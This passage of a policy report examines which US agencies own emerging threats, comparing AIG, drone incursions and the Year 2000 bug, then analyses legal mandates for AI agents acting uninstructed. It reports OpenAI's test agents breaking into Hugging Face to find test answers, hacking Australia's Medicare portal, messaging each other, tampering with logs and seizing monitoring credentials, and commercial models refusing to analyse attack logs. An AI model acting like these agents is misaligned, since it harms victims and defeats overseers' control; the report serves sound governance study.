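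OTS had sought the job of supervising AIG, though. Financial firms could choose their regulator, and OTS was funded by fees from the firms it supervised, many of which had failed in the savings and loan crisis around 1989. This does not fit well with James Q. Wilson's view that agencies avoid work far from their central task. OTS took on such work for the income, and its staff then concentrated on AIG's thrift, which they knew how to supervise.

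State insurance regulators did somewhat better with another of AIG's problems. AIG's life insurers lent out securities in return for cash and invested the cash in mortgage-backed securities. New York's regulators noticed this in 2006 but did not object, because the mortgage-backed securities had top credit ratings. Texas examiners found it in mid-2007, and the states pressed AIG to wind the programme down. The Texas examiners told OTS about it in November 2007, but OTS did not follow up. By September 2008 the programme had shrunk from $76 billion to $58 billion, which was still far too large when the securities' borrowers all wanted their cash back.

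In August 2008 OTS told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which did not supervise AIG, that it was "generally comfortable" with the company's access to cash. The New York Fed's staff disagreed. On 16 September the New York Fed lent AIG $85 billion, using an emergency power to lend to companies that are not banks. McDonald and Paulson, in a study of AIG's near-failure, put the company's losses for 2008 at $99.3 billion and the government assistance available to it at $182.3 billion. In 2010 the Congressional Budget Office expected taxpayers to lose $36 billion, but the Treasury reported in December 2012 that the government had recovered all its money, with a gain of $22.7 billion.

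The inquiry blamed AIG's risk management first. It also concluded that AIG had picked a weak regulator, and that OTS had lacked the ability to supervise such a company and had not understood that its job included overseeing Financial Products. The Office of Thrift Supervision (2010) pointed out that Financial Products had been operating long before OTS became AIG's supervisor in 2000. Mike Roster, a lawyer who specialises in financial regulation, told NPR that no regulator would have caught the problem and that Congress deserved more of the blame because it passed the 2000 law. He may be right about 2005, when the securities had excellent ratings and house prices were rising. His argument is much weaker for the months after AIG published its losses in February 2008.

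The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission rejected the view that regulators had lacked the power to act in the wider crisis. AIG is a mixed case, because Congress had removed the swaps from the oversight of the regulators best equipped to judge them, and the one remaining regulator, OTS, had some power over the company but was prepared only for the failure of a savings bank. In 2010 Congress abolished OTS, gave the securities and commodities regulators authority over swaps, and created a council of regulators to look for dangers that no single regulator would see.

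### Small drones over bases and New Jersey

In December 2023 drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia on 17 nights. The base had launched fighters on 11 September 2001 and now housed some of the Air Force's most advanced jets. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2024 that officials had considered jamming the drones but feared disrupting emergency calls and local Wi-Fi. They also worried that directed-energy weapons such as lasers would endanger airliners. In the end the Air Force moved some of its jets to another base.

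Langley was one of many such bases. General Gregory Guillot, the head of NORAD and US Northern Command, told senators in February 2025 that the military had detected drones about 350 times over some 100 installations in the previous year. Officials had still not said publicly who flew the drones over Langley.

Stopping a drone takes several steps, and the law had divided them among agencies:

- Detecting it. NORAD built its radars to find aircraft and missiles, and they often miss small objects flying low. Some bases had better sensors, but most police forces relied on people calling in. Equipment that listens to a drone's radio link can break wiretapping law, as federal agencies warned local authorities in 2020.
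- Identifying it. The FAA registers drones, and since March 2024 it has enforced a rule that most of them broadcast an identification signal. This works like a number plate, and an operator with something to hide can leave it off. Finding that operator on the ground is a job for the police or the FBI.
- Bringing it down. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one is normally a crime. Congress made an exception for the Defense Department in 2016 and for the Justice and Homeland Security departments in 2018, but only for certain places and missions. According to Guillot, the Defense exception covered only about half of the military's 360 or so domestic installations.

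The FAA could close airspace and fine operators, but it had no way to stop a drone in flight. Agencies with jammers had to coordinate with the FAA before using them where they might affect other aircraft. State and local police were usually nearest, but they had no power to bring a drone down. A base commander could therefore see a drone enter the base without knowing who owned it, and would lose any authority over it once it left.

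The New Jersey sightings began in November 2024, some of them near Picatinny Arsenal, an Army research site. The FBI received more than 5,000 tips and judged about 100 of them worth pursuing. On 16 December the FBI, the FAA, and the Defense and Homeland Security departments said jointly that people had been seeing lawful drones, ordinary aeroplanes, helicopters and stars. In January 2025 the new administration's press secretary said that the FAA had authorised many of the drones for research and other purposes. The two explanations overlap but differ, and neither came with much supporting detail.

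There may never have been a threat over New Jersey. If there was none, broader authority to shoot down drones would have made things worse, because people would have been aiming at airliners. Residents needed one agency that could quickly tell them what was in the sky, but four agencies took about a month to issue a statement explaining it. At Langley, by contrast, the drones were real and officers on the base could see them.

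In June 2025 President Trump ordered a federal task force on drones and airspace. In August the Pentagon set up Joint Interagency Task Force 401, led by the Army, to buy and use counter-drone equipment faster. The annual defence law of December 2025 included the SAFER SKIES Act, which extended the counter-drone powers of the Justice and Homeland Security departments to 2031 and let federally trained state and local police bring down drones. Until then Congress had often renewed the departments' powers for only months at a time, which made it hard for agencies to plan.

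The early results were uneven. Guillot told reporters in the autumn of 2025 that the military was stopping about a quarter of the drones it detected over its bases, compared with almost none a year earlier. But in January 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials at some bases still did not know whether the law covered them. Luke Air Force Base in Arizona, which trains F-35 pilots, was not covered because the law's list of protected missions did not include training.

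In February 2026 the FAA suddenly closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, and reopened it within hours. The administration blamed Mexican cartel drones. News organisations reported that border officers had been using an anti-drone laser on loan from the Pentagon before the FAA had finished assessing its safety, and that one of their targets was a party balloon. Later that month, according to members of Congress, the military used a laser to shoot down a drone belonging to the border agency. The agencies had acquired anti-drone weapons before they had learned to decide together how to use them, which is almost the reverse of the problem at Langley.

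### The Year 2000 computer bug

Many older programs stored a year as two digits to save memory. On 1 January 2000 they would read "00" as 1900, and might then miscalculate ages, interest and due dates, or stop working. Programmers had known about this for decades, and the Social Security Administration began repairs in 1989. Most other agencies started much later. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote to President Clinton in July 1996 asking him to put someone in charge, and federal auditors added the bug to their list of high-risk problems in early 1997.

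In February 1998 Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion and chose John Koskinen, a former senior budget official, to chair it. His order left each agency head responsible for that agency's own computers. Koskinen's job was to keep the agencies working on the problem and to work with states, companies and foreign governments, over which he had no authority. He relied on trade associations to survey their members. Congress helped in October 1998 by limiting companies' liability for what they disclosed about their readiness, since lawyers had been advising companies to say nothing.

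Progress was easy to follow because agencies reported every quarter to the White House budget office, which published the share of critical systems that were ready. That share rose from 21% in May 1997 to 92% at the end of March 1999 and 99.9% that December. Representative Stephen Horn, who chaired a House oversight subcommittee, used the figures to grade departments and gave several an F. The government spent about $8.5 billion on its own systems, including emergency money from Congress, and the Commerce Department estimated the cost to the whole country at around $100 billion.

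Very little went wrong when the year changed to 2000. The Pentagon lost the use of some spy-satellite data for several hours, and wind-shear alarms failed briefly at a few airports.

People have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster. The Senate's special committee on the problem titled its final report *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted*. The economist John Quiggin argued that the danger had been greatly exaggerated. He pointed out that countries and small businesses that had done little had about as few failures as those that had spent heavily, and that it would often have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever broke.

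Defenders of the programme reply that countries such as Italy and Russia depended less on old, interconnected systems, and that late starters benefited from software that American companies had already corrected. Testing also found many real faults before 2000, which is enough to show that the bug existed and that some repairs were necessary, but not that $100 billion was the right amount to spend. The readiness figures do not establish that either, because they counted repaired systems rather than the harm each would have done if left unrepaired.

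Even if Quiggin is right that the Year 2000 bug did not deserve so much work, the programme is a useful comparison because the government assigned responsibility for a new problem and the work got done.

### The cases compared by function

The table sets out who performed each of the five functions of an owner.

| Function | AIG, to September 2008 | Small drones, 2023–2024 | Year 2000 bug |
|---|---|---|---|
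| Warning | The thrift regulator judged the risk too small to measure | Congress and the agencies knew of the danger and passed narrow, partly temporary laws | A senator and federal auditors warned in public three years ahead |
| Detection | AIG's trading partners, when they demanded cash | Base staff and residents, mostly without suitable sensors | Each agency, by testing its own systems |
| Decision | The thrift regulator on paper, the Federal Reserve and Treasury in the end | Split between the FAA, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security | Each agency head, with Koskinen checking |
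| Action | The New York Fed, with an emergency loan | Certain federal teams, at certain sites | Programmers in agencies and companies |
| Accounting afterwards | Congressional hearings, an oversight panel and a national inquiry | Short official statements that did not fully agree | Quarterly public reports before the date, and a Senate report after it |

The Year 2000 programme had a fixed deadline, so no one could put the work off indefinitely or claim that the threat had passed. Agencies could do most of the work on their own computers, without first settling who had authority over whom. Published figures let outsiders see which departments were behind, and Congress paid for the repairs.

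Koskinen had few formal powers. Three months after appointing him, Clinton made Richard Clarke national coordinator for counterterrorism, also with a White House title and little control over the agencies. The similarity suggests that the title mattered less than the deadline, the figures and the money. Clarke had no deadline, and nobody could publish a percentage showing the government's progress against al Qaeda.

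The bug was also unusually easy to deal with. It had no operator who could adapt to the defences, and nobody stood to lose much if agencies repaired it, whereas AIG was earning money from its swaps until 2007. Drones have many legitimate users, and a drone that behaves suspiciously may belong to one of them.

Three cases are too few to separate these explanations. Suppose a condition has no influence on whether agencies find an owner for a threat in time, and is present in half of all cases. The probability that it is present in the one success and absent from the other two cases is 0.5³, or one in eight. Someone who checks ten independent conditions like this has about a 74% chance of finding at least one that fits this pattern. The deadline, the divisible work, the public figures and the money all fit it, but any of them might fit by chance.

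The cases are more useful for ruling out explanations. Knowing about a threat is evidently not enough, since Congress had been passing drone laws for seven years before the flights over Langley. Giving one agency formal responsibility is not enough either, as AIG's collapse showed. The Year 2000 programme counts against the idea that the federal government can reform only after a disaster, though in that case officials knew the date of the threatened disaster in advance.

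## What US law and agency charters assign when an AI system acts on its own

Senators assumed nobody had regulated AIG's swaps until the head of a small agency told them he had. An agency can have a mandate that hardly anyone knows about, so the laws and agency charters are worth reading before concluding that no agency would be responsible if an AI system caused harm on its own.

Most of the relevant texts deal with cyber incidents in general and were written mainly with hackers, criminal gangs and foreign governments in mind. The main exception is the voluntary guidance of October 2026 on AI agents that act without instructions.

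### Presidential Policy Directive 41

President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 41 in July 2016 to settle which agencies lead the response to a serious cyber incident. The directive, *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (White House, 2016), defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computers, networks, physical infrastructure controlled by computers, or the information on them. The definition does not mention a human attacker, and the opening paragraph lists malfunction and human error alongside malicious activity. So if an AI agent broke into a company's servers, that would be a cyber incident even if no one had told it to.

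If the incident is likely to do demonstrable harm to the country's security, economy, or public health and safety, among other things, it counts as "significant" and the directive assigns lead agencies:

- The FBI, on behalf of the Justice Department, leads threat response. This means investigating at the victim's site, collecting evidence, working out who was responsible and disrupting them.
- The Department of Homeland Security leads asset response, now through CISA. This is technical help for the victim and for others with the same weakness.
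- The office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support, which means building a shared picture of the threat.

A private company that suffers an incident manages its own business recovery, and the government typically stays out of it.

CISA's *DHS Role in Cyber Incident Response* describes threat response more narrowly, as "the investigation of the crime". Government Technology's *Presidential Policy Directive PPD 41 United States Cyber Incident Coordination* reproduces a message in which officials compared a cyber incident to arson, with the asset responders as the firefighters. The comparison works well for hackers, but an AI system that causes harm on its own is more like faulty wiring. Firefighters respond to any fire, while detectives drop the case if nobody set it. The directive doesn't assign anyone to inspect the AI system and make its owner fix it.

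A lead agency also does not command the others. In a significant incident, the agencies can form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, but each keeps control of its own people and equipment, and the group changes nobody's legal authority. CISA (2024) wrote in a draft of the national response plan that the plan was not, and could not be, a step-by-step manual, because every incident is different. As this report uses the terms, federal planners have therefore named lead agencies but not an owner.

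The Trump administration intended to re-examine the directive while carrying out its own cyber strategy, according to Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*, which relayed a report by Nextgov/FCW. The FBI cited the directive in September 2026 as the basis for its leading role, so the division of work still appears to be in force.

### The FBI and the problem of intent

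In its cyber strategy of 9 September 2026, the FBI named a second source of authority, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is the main federal law against hacking. The Act applies to "whoever" commits the acts it describes. In federal law that word includes individuals and companies but not software, so a prosecutor has to charge a person or a company.

The prosecutor must also prove the defendant's state of mind. Even the offences in the Act that require only recklessness about the damage require the defendant to have intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. If an agent breaks into another firm's servers to find the answers to a security test, the developer's staff intended the test but not the break-in. The agent may have acted deliberately, in whatever sense software can, but nobody can prosecute it.

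Lawyers disagree about how far this protects developers. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, the former prosecutor Michael Zweiback said that the Justice Department had statutes it could use against a company that had been "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". Kiran Raj, a former senior official at the department, thought it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to the company that ran it. Raj seems to have the better reading of the Act, at least for a first incident. A company that repeated the same test after its agents had broken out once would find it harder to claim that it had not intended the second breakout.

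FBI Director Kash Patel took a narrow view when Senator Josh Hawley questioned him at a hearing in September 2026. He called the issue "the new frontier", but said the Bureau should spend its resources on people who created models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". He added that the government could not punish people who had lawfully built something that a criminal then took and changed.

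In both of Patel's examples, a criminal either builds the model or alters it. Neither describes what had happened that summer, when a lawful company's unaltered model broke into someone else's network. Patel was answering a question rather than issuing a policy, and Attorney General Todd Blanche has said that the department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violated criminal law. Still, Patel's answer fits James Q. Wilson's prediction that an agency will claim the part of a new problem that most resembles its existing work.

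The Bureau's methods also assume a human opponent. "Every adversary depends on people, structure, tools, and money," Brett Leatherman of its Cyber Division said in MeriTalk's *FBI Releases New Cyber Strategy*. The FBI arrests the people it can reach and takes infrastructure, funds and tools from those it can't. Mondaq's *Declassified* summarises the strategy's promise to victims as "pursue the actor, not the victim", and notes that the Bureau can use remote tools to disrupt an attack with a court's permission.

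Intent can matter during an investigation as well as at trial. A search warrant normally requires probable cause to believe that someone has committed a crime. This requirement may not be an obstacle in the first hours, because investigators will reasonably suspect a hacker. It could become an obstacle if they learn, while the agent is still running, that there is no hacker.

Civil law depends less on intent. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared a careless developer to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. This is roughly how negligence law works: a company pays for harm it should have taken care to avoid. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm said that state-law negligence and product liability claims might already apply to AI breaches. He also urged Congress to consider strict liability, which requires no proof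 of fault, when an AI agent causes injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Otherwise, he said, existing law would produce "a lot of confusing case law" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

One such case had begun the day before, when a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law over its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. The group did not ask for money. It asked for an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Even if the group wins and OpenAI is held to account, the suit was filed in September, too late to stop the July break-in.

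### CISA and the incident-reporting rule

CISA's role raises fewer problems of principle, because it can help a victim clean up a network without knowing who or what got in. But it mostly advises and assists. Axios' *Trump administration drops first cybersecurity strategy of second term* (2026) also reported in March that the agency had lost at least a third of its staff and that its acting director had just moved to another post.

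CISA also needs to learn of incidents, so Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which told CISA to write a rule requiring companies to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 but missed the legal deadline for a final rule in October 2025, and then its own targets of May and September 2026. According to MeriTalk (2026), CISA sent the final version to the White House on 1 October, and it was still under review in mid-November. Until the rule takes effect, no company has to report anything under the Act.

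The proposed rule is broad. It would affect about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to an estimate in Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026), and CISA could subpoena information from them. But companies and members of Congress complained about that breadth, and Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that it is unclear how CISA will now define a "covered entity". Until it does, AI developers cannot be sure whether the rule would cover them.

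Even a broad rule might not require a report from the AI developer, the company that knows most about what its agent did. The 2022 law puts the duty to report on the organisation that experiences an incident. If a developer's agent broke into a large hospital's network, the hospital would have to report it. The hospital might know that its files had been copied, but not that an AI agent had copied them or what the agent's instructions were. The developer could learn both from its logs, but it would have to report only if the rule covered it and the event also counted as an incident on its own systems.

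CISA meanwhile introduced a more detailed voluntary form on 9 November. It has questions about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats, and uses a standard catalogue of attackers' methods to describe "adversary activity". A victim could describe an AI agent's break-in this way, since agents use many of the same methods as people, but the form would be less useful for explaining that there may have been no adversary.

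Some companies already have other reporting duties. Cleared defence contractors must tell the Pentagon about cyber incidents within 72 hours, and listed companies must tell investors within four business days of deciding that an incident is material. The 2022 law would also improve on the arrangements of 2001 in that an FBI analyst would not have to guess what to ask for. Federal agencies that receive reports of covered incidents have to share them with CISA, which has to make them available to the other agencies that need them, as SC Media's *One report, many missions* explains.

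### The NSA, NIST and the FTC

The NSA can give some orders, but only inside the government. In June 2026 President Trump made its director the "national manager" for national security systems, the computers that handle classified and military work. ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* lists emergency directives to agencies among the manager's powers. The Secretary of Homeland Security has a similar power, exercised by CISA, over the ordinary systems of civilian agencies. If an AI agent were loose on a Treasury network, officials could order the Treasury to disconnect it, but they could not use either power on an agent running in a private company's data centre.

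An August 2026 memorandum allows vetted American companies to carry out cyber operations that spy on or disrupt foreign criminal organisations, according to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Cyber Ops Against TCOs*. Officials from both the Justice and Homeland Security departments must first approve each operation. An American developer's AI agent acting without instructions is neither foreign nor a criminal organisation, so the programme would not cover operations against it.

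NIST's AI centre, CAISI, tests advanced models. It probably has more staff who understand why AI agents misbehave than most agencies do, but it cannot compel a company to do anything.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without proving intent. It enforces the federal law against unfair or deceptive business practices, which Ohm mentioned at the hearing as another possible route. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Running dangerous tests behind weak safeguards might qualify, and advertising safeguards that did not exist could be deceptive. But the FTC would have to show harm to consumers, and an AI breach may have hurt only another company. The FTC also builds cases over months or years, so it is much better suited to investigating an incident afterward than to responding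 to one.

### The guidance of October 2026

NIST, the NSA and CISA published their *Key Practices* on 16 October 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the document resulted from a recommendation in the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan that NIST include AI in the government's existing methods for handling incidents.

In a footnote, NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target, from an SI control incident, in which an AI system is the source. The two can overlap, as when an agent breaks into another company's network, but either can happen alone. A hacker who steals an AI company's files causes only a cybersecurity incident. An agent that makes unauthorised payments through an account it is allowed to use may cause only a control incident.

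This was a considerable change from two years earlier. In 2024, CISA held an exercise on AI incidents with more than 50 experts, in which the AI system was the victim. The exercise covered incidents that endangered an AI system, other systems that depended on it, or the information they held, SecurityWeek reported.

Excluding instructed actions, such as obeying commands that a criminal has planted, keeps the new category small and avoids duplicating the FBI's work. Mixed cases will be hard to classify. An agent might obey a planted command to open one file and then, without instruction, use a password in that file to enter another network. A company would have to work out which step caused the harm before it could classify the incident.

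Under these practices, companies should decide in advance when to shut an agent down, keep logs that the agent cannot alter, and have people check the key facts with the help of models from a different family. Before restarting the agent, they should replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. Senior leaders should accept the remaining risk in person. The agencies are still working out how to score an incident's severity, so there is no common scale for deciding when an incident is serious enough to involve the government.

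The National Law Review sets out the order in which a company should tell others:

1. It notifies the organisations whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including those that were not the final target.
2. It makes any reports that the law requires, including cyber incident reports to CISA and law enforcement.
3. It voluntarily gives NIST's and the NSA's AI centres details of the control incident or near-miss, concentrating on what the agent did without permission and why.
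4. It informs the public, where appropriate.

The second step does little until the reporting rule takes effect, and a control incident that is not also a cyber incident may never go through it. The third step produces the information most useful for preventing another incident, but companies can skip it.

The guidance covers detection, decision, action and much of the accounting, but it leaves nearly all of this to the company whose agent misbehaved. It is reasonable for the company to respond first, since it has the logs and can shut the agent off. Relying on the company alone is a weaker arrangement, because it also bears the cost of stopping the agent. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as aiming the document particularly at unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards", so companies that only use agents may not realise that it could apply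 to them.

Outside auditors are supposed to provide some check, but Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reported complaints that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too much on a few small research organisations to examine them. Johnson also called the document the most detailed federal guidance yet on securing AI tests. The guidance may gain some force through the courts. The *National Law Review* expects it to become a benchmark for reasonable care, which would make a developer that ignored it more vulnerable to negligence claims.

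### Who must warn, detect, decide, act and account

The table applies the five functions of an owner to an AI agent that a private company runs and that causes harm nobody instructed.

| Function | Who has a task or a power | What nobody has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | CISA and the FBI for cyber threats; the Director of National Intelligence for shared intelligence; the NIST and NSA centres, from voluntary reports | Warn specifically of uninstructed action by AI systems |
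| Detection | The company, under voluntary guidance; the victim; CISA and the NSA on government systems | Watch private companies' agents from outside |
| Decision | The company's leaders; CISA and the NSA for government systems; some industry regulators within their own fields | Decide whether a private company must shut its agent down |
| Action | The company; CISA, by helping victims; the FBI, if it suspects a crime | Contain the agent if the company cannot or will not |
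| Accounting afterwards | The FBI and Justice Department for crimes; the FTC for unfair or deceptive practices; courts in private lawsuits | Establish the cause when there was no crime |

Warning looks like the best-covered task, though recent warnings have mostly been about people using AI. On 30 November 2026, CISA issued an alert about software that uses AI agents to carry out attacks, and the FBI began a 90-day defence campaign called Countershift. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) describes the danger in CISA's alert as human attackers working faster and against more targets. The FBI's advice also includes limiting what AI tools can do and requiring a person's approval for important decisions, according to MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign*. ExecutiveGov reported that the Department of Homeland Security plans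 a centre for sharing information on AI threats among critical industries. The centre might eventually take on warnings about AI systems that act on their own.

The government depends on developers' cooperation to detect when an AI system acts on its own. Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* reported that, after the Hugging Face breach, Senator Chris Van Hollen called on OpenAI's chief executive to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. His request suggests that the agencies could not already demand this information.

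The most serious omission is that no law or charter assigns the decision to shut down an AI agent. A court could order a company to stop, and a president might try to use emergency powers, but neither is a standing arrangement with staff who have practised it. In 2001, by contrast, it was clear who could authorise shooting down an airliner, but they were hard to reach in time.

### Assumptions about the attacker

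The hijacking protocol of 2001 assumed, based on earlier hijackings, that the plane would be easy to identify, that there would be plenty of time, and that the hijackers would want to bargain. Cyber response assumes, based on earlier hacking cases, that a person is responsible, that this person meant to do it, and that the attack has a foreign or a domestic origin.

When an AI agent acts without instructions, no person is responsible in the way investigators are used to. But a company ran the agent, and that company usually has an address, lawyers and a reason to cooperate, so investigators can deal with it much more easily than with a criminal gang. Of the four things Leatherman said every adversary depends on, an agent still needs structure and tools, which the FBI could seize. Arrest and extradition would not work against an agent, just as patient negotiation did not work against hijackers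 who planned to die.

The assumption of intent fails almost by definition, since nobody told the agent to cause the harm. In 2001, airline crews and the military were ready to respond but had the wrong tactics because they mistook the hijackers' motives. With an AI agent, the agency that leads the investigation could conclude that the case is outside its mandate, because without intent there may be no crime.

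The third assumption holds up better. The White House gave the FBI the lead in threat response partly because a foreign government might be behind a significant incident and the FBI can work on both criminal and national security cases. An AI agent that started in California and used servers in Germany would not fall between two agencies as Khalid al Mihdhar did. The NSA is more constrained, because its intelligence powers are directed abroad and most leading AI developers are American.

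The old protocol's assumptions about identification and time are also relevant. Chris Painter, president of the AI testing organisation METR, told the Senate hearing that OpenAI's agents had tried to interfere with logs and disguise how they had completed their tasks, which is similar to switching off a transponder. Leatherman said that attackers using one automated tool had sometimes gone from picking a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Those attackers were human, but an agent acting alone is unlikely to be slower. A 72-hour reporting deadline may be adequate for studying such an incident, but it is too long for stopping one in progress.

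### Whether existing mandates are enough

Many security professionals think this makes the problem sound newer than it is. Johnson (2026) interviewed several of them for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. Matt Hartman, a former senior CISA official, said that companies could monitor agents, restrict their permissions and detect abnormal behaviour, as they do with other cyber risks, with some loss of speed and capability. Matt Tait, who used to work for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that the most capable models could not escape and run elsewhere because they need what are effectively supercomputers. Ciaran Martin, the former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dismissed a warning that AI agents might soon take over the internet, because it did not explain how they would persist there or evade law enforcement.

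Their argument about companies could also apply to agencies. On this view, Directive 41 covers a break-in whatever its cause, CISA already knows how to help, and putting a new agency in charge would only give victims another office to call. At the Senate hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos asked for a clearer federal point of contact during attacks, which is nearly the opposite of asking for another agency.

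Much of this is right for break-ins. CISA noted in its November alert that AI attack tools had not changed the methods attackers use or the weaknesses they look for, so the same defences should work against an agent that nobody instructed. Tait's point means that the developer can normally turn the agent off, but the agent can still do damage over the network without its model leaving the developer's data centre. Someone still has to make sure that the developer uses those controls, and some of the same experts complained about the absence of federal oversight.

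The argument is weaker when the harm does not come from a break-in. Suppose a chemical distributor gives an AI agent an email account, a budget and the job of emptying a warehouse by Friday. To get a cheaper rate, the agent tells a haulage firm that drums of toxic solvent contain cleaning supplies. One load leaks on a motorway and injures the driver. Nobody told the agent to lie. It used only accounts the company had given it, and every computer involved worked properly.

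This incident would be hard to classify as a cyber incident under Directive 41 or as unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Firewalls and password checks would not have prevented it. Requiring a person to approve every shipment might have, and that is a fairly ordinary control, though it makes the agent somewhat less convenient. The incident does fit the October definition of a control incident, because the agent broke an obvious but unwritten limit on its task.

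Firefighters and police would deal with the road after the leak, and environmental officials would deal with the spill. Federal transport regulators can order a shipper to stop moving dangerous goods immediately if there is an imminent hazard. The FBI and CISA have no similar power to stop a private company. Existing mandates cover the physical harm quite well because the regulators responsible for it have never had to ask whether anyone intended it.

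But two hundred other companies might be using the same agent, and it might have found similar savings in medical waste, building materials or food. Each regulator would see a few accidents in its own industry and investigate the companies involved. No regulator would be responsible for noticing that one AI system had caused all the accidents. CAISI would be the obvious agency to combine the reports, but it would receive them only if the companies worked out what had happened and chose to tell it.

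## Who was told and who acted in the AI breaches of 2026

During 2026 several AI companies found that agents they were testing had got into other organisations' computers without being told to attack them. The companies usually told the victims, sometimes months later. Governments mostly learned of an attack when the victim reported it, or when the target was a government website.

### Hugging Face

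Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other companies and researchers. Its staff noticed an intruder on its servers over the weekend of 11 July. They ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal account cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. They first tried to analyse the attack logs with American commercial models, which refused because the logs contained real attack commands, and then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model.

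Hugging Face's staff could tell that the intruder was an autonomous agent, but not whose it was. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, so the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) announced the next day that its models were responsible. The agents had been taking a test of how well they could exploit software flaws, and had gone looking for the answers.

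Hugging Face had complained to law enforcement about an unknown hacker, but the complaint now concerned OpenAI, a company it was working with. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint.

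OpenAI had received several warnings. The company wrote in its technical report on the breach that around 26 May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal software service, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and restarted the tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

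The responders in June had seen that the agents were passing messages, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand how much this mattered. CIA staff had made a similar mistake in 2000 with the cable about Nawaf al Hazmi's flight. OpenAI's staff also had an innocent explanation for the agents' behaviour, since agents taking a hacking test are expected to try to hack things. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It promised to specify which teams must take part in such a response and who may decide to pause or end the activity, which had evidently not been clear enough even though OpenAI was the only organisation that could switch the agents off.

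The response on 19 July was faster. The monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, the agents gained deeper control of OpenAI's own research systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool. OpenAI stopped all use of the main model involved on 25 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family.

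On 23 July a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the President's technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). By then Hugging Face had ended the attack on its servers and OpenAI had blocked the test.

### The Medicare portal in Australia

The most detailed record of a government's response comes from Australia, where the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from these messages.

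OpenAI had assigned an agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time (still 18 June in the United States), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. It was reviewing old tests because of the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September, at 2:42 in the morning in Australia, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The news then travelled through the government over nine days:

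- 11 September: Services Australia's security staff found the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: They confirmed the flaw, rated the incident "low" in impact, told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cyber security, and took the portal offline.
- 16 September: The directorate contacted OpenAI's Australian team to ask for more context.
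- 17 September: Services Australia briefed the responsible minister's advisers.
- 19 September: The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and the government's AI Safety Institute heard about it.

The institute was among the last to know. On 19 September someone in the minister's office texted Garrett McDonald, the head of information security at Services Australia, to ask whether his agency had contacted the institute. He replied that it had not, because it had first focused on dealing with the breach "from a cyber incident perspective". The minister's office suggested advising the institute on the Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

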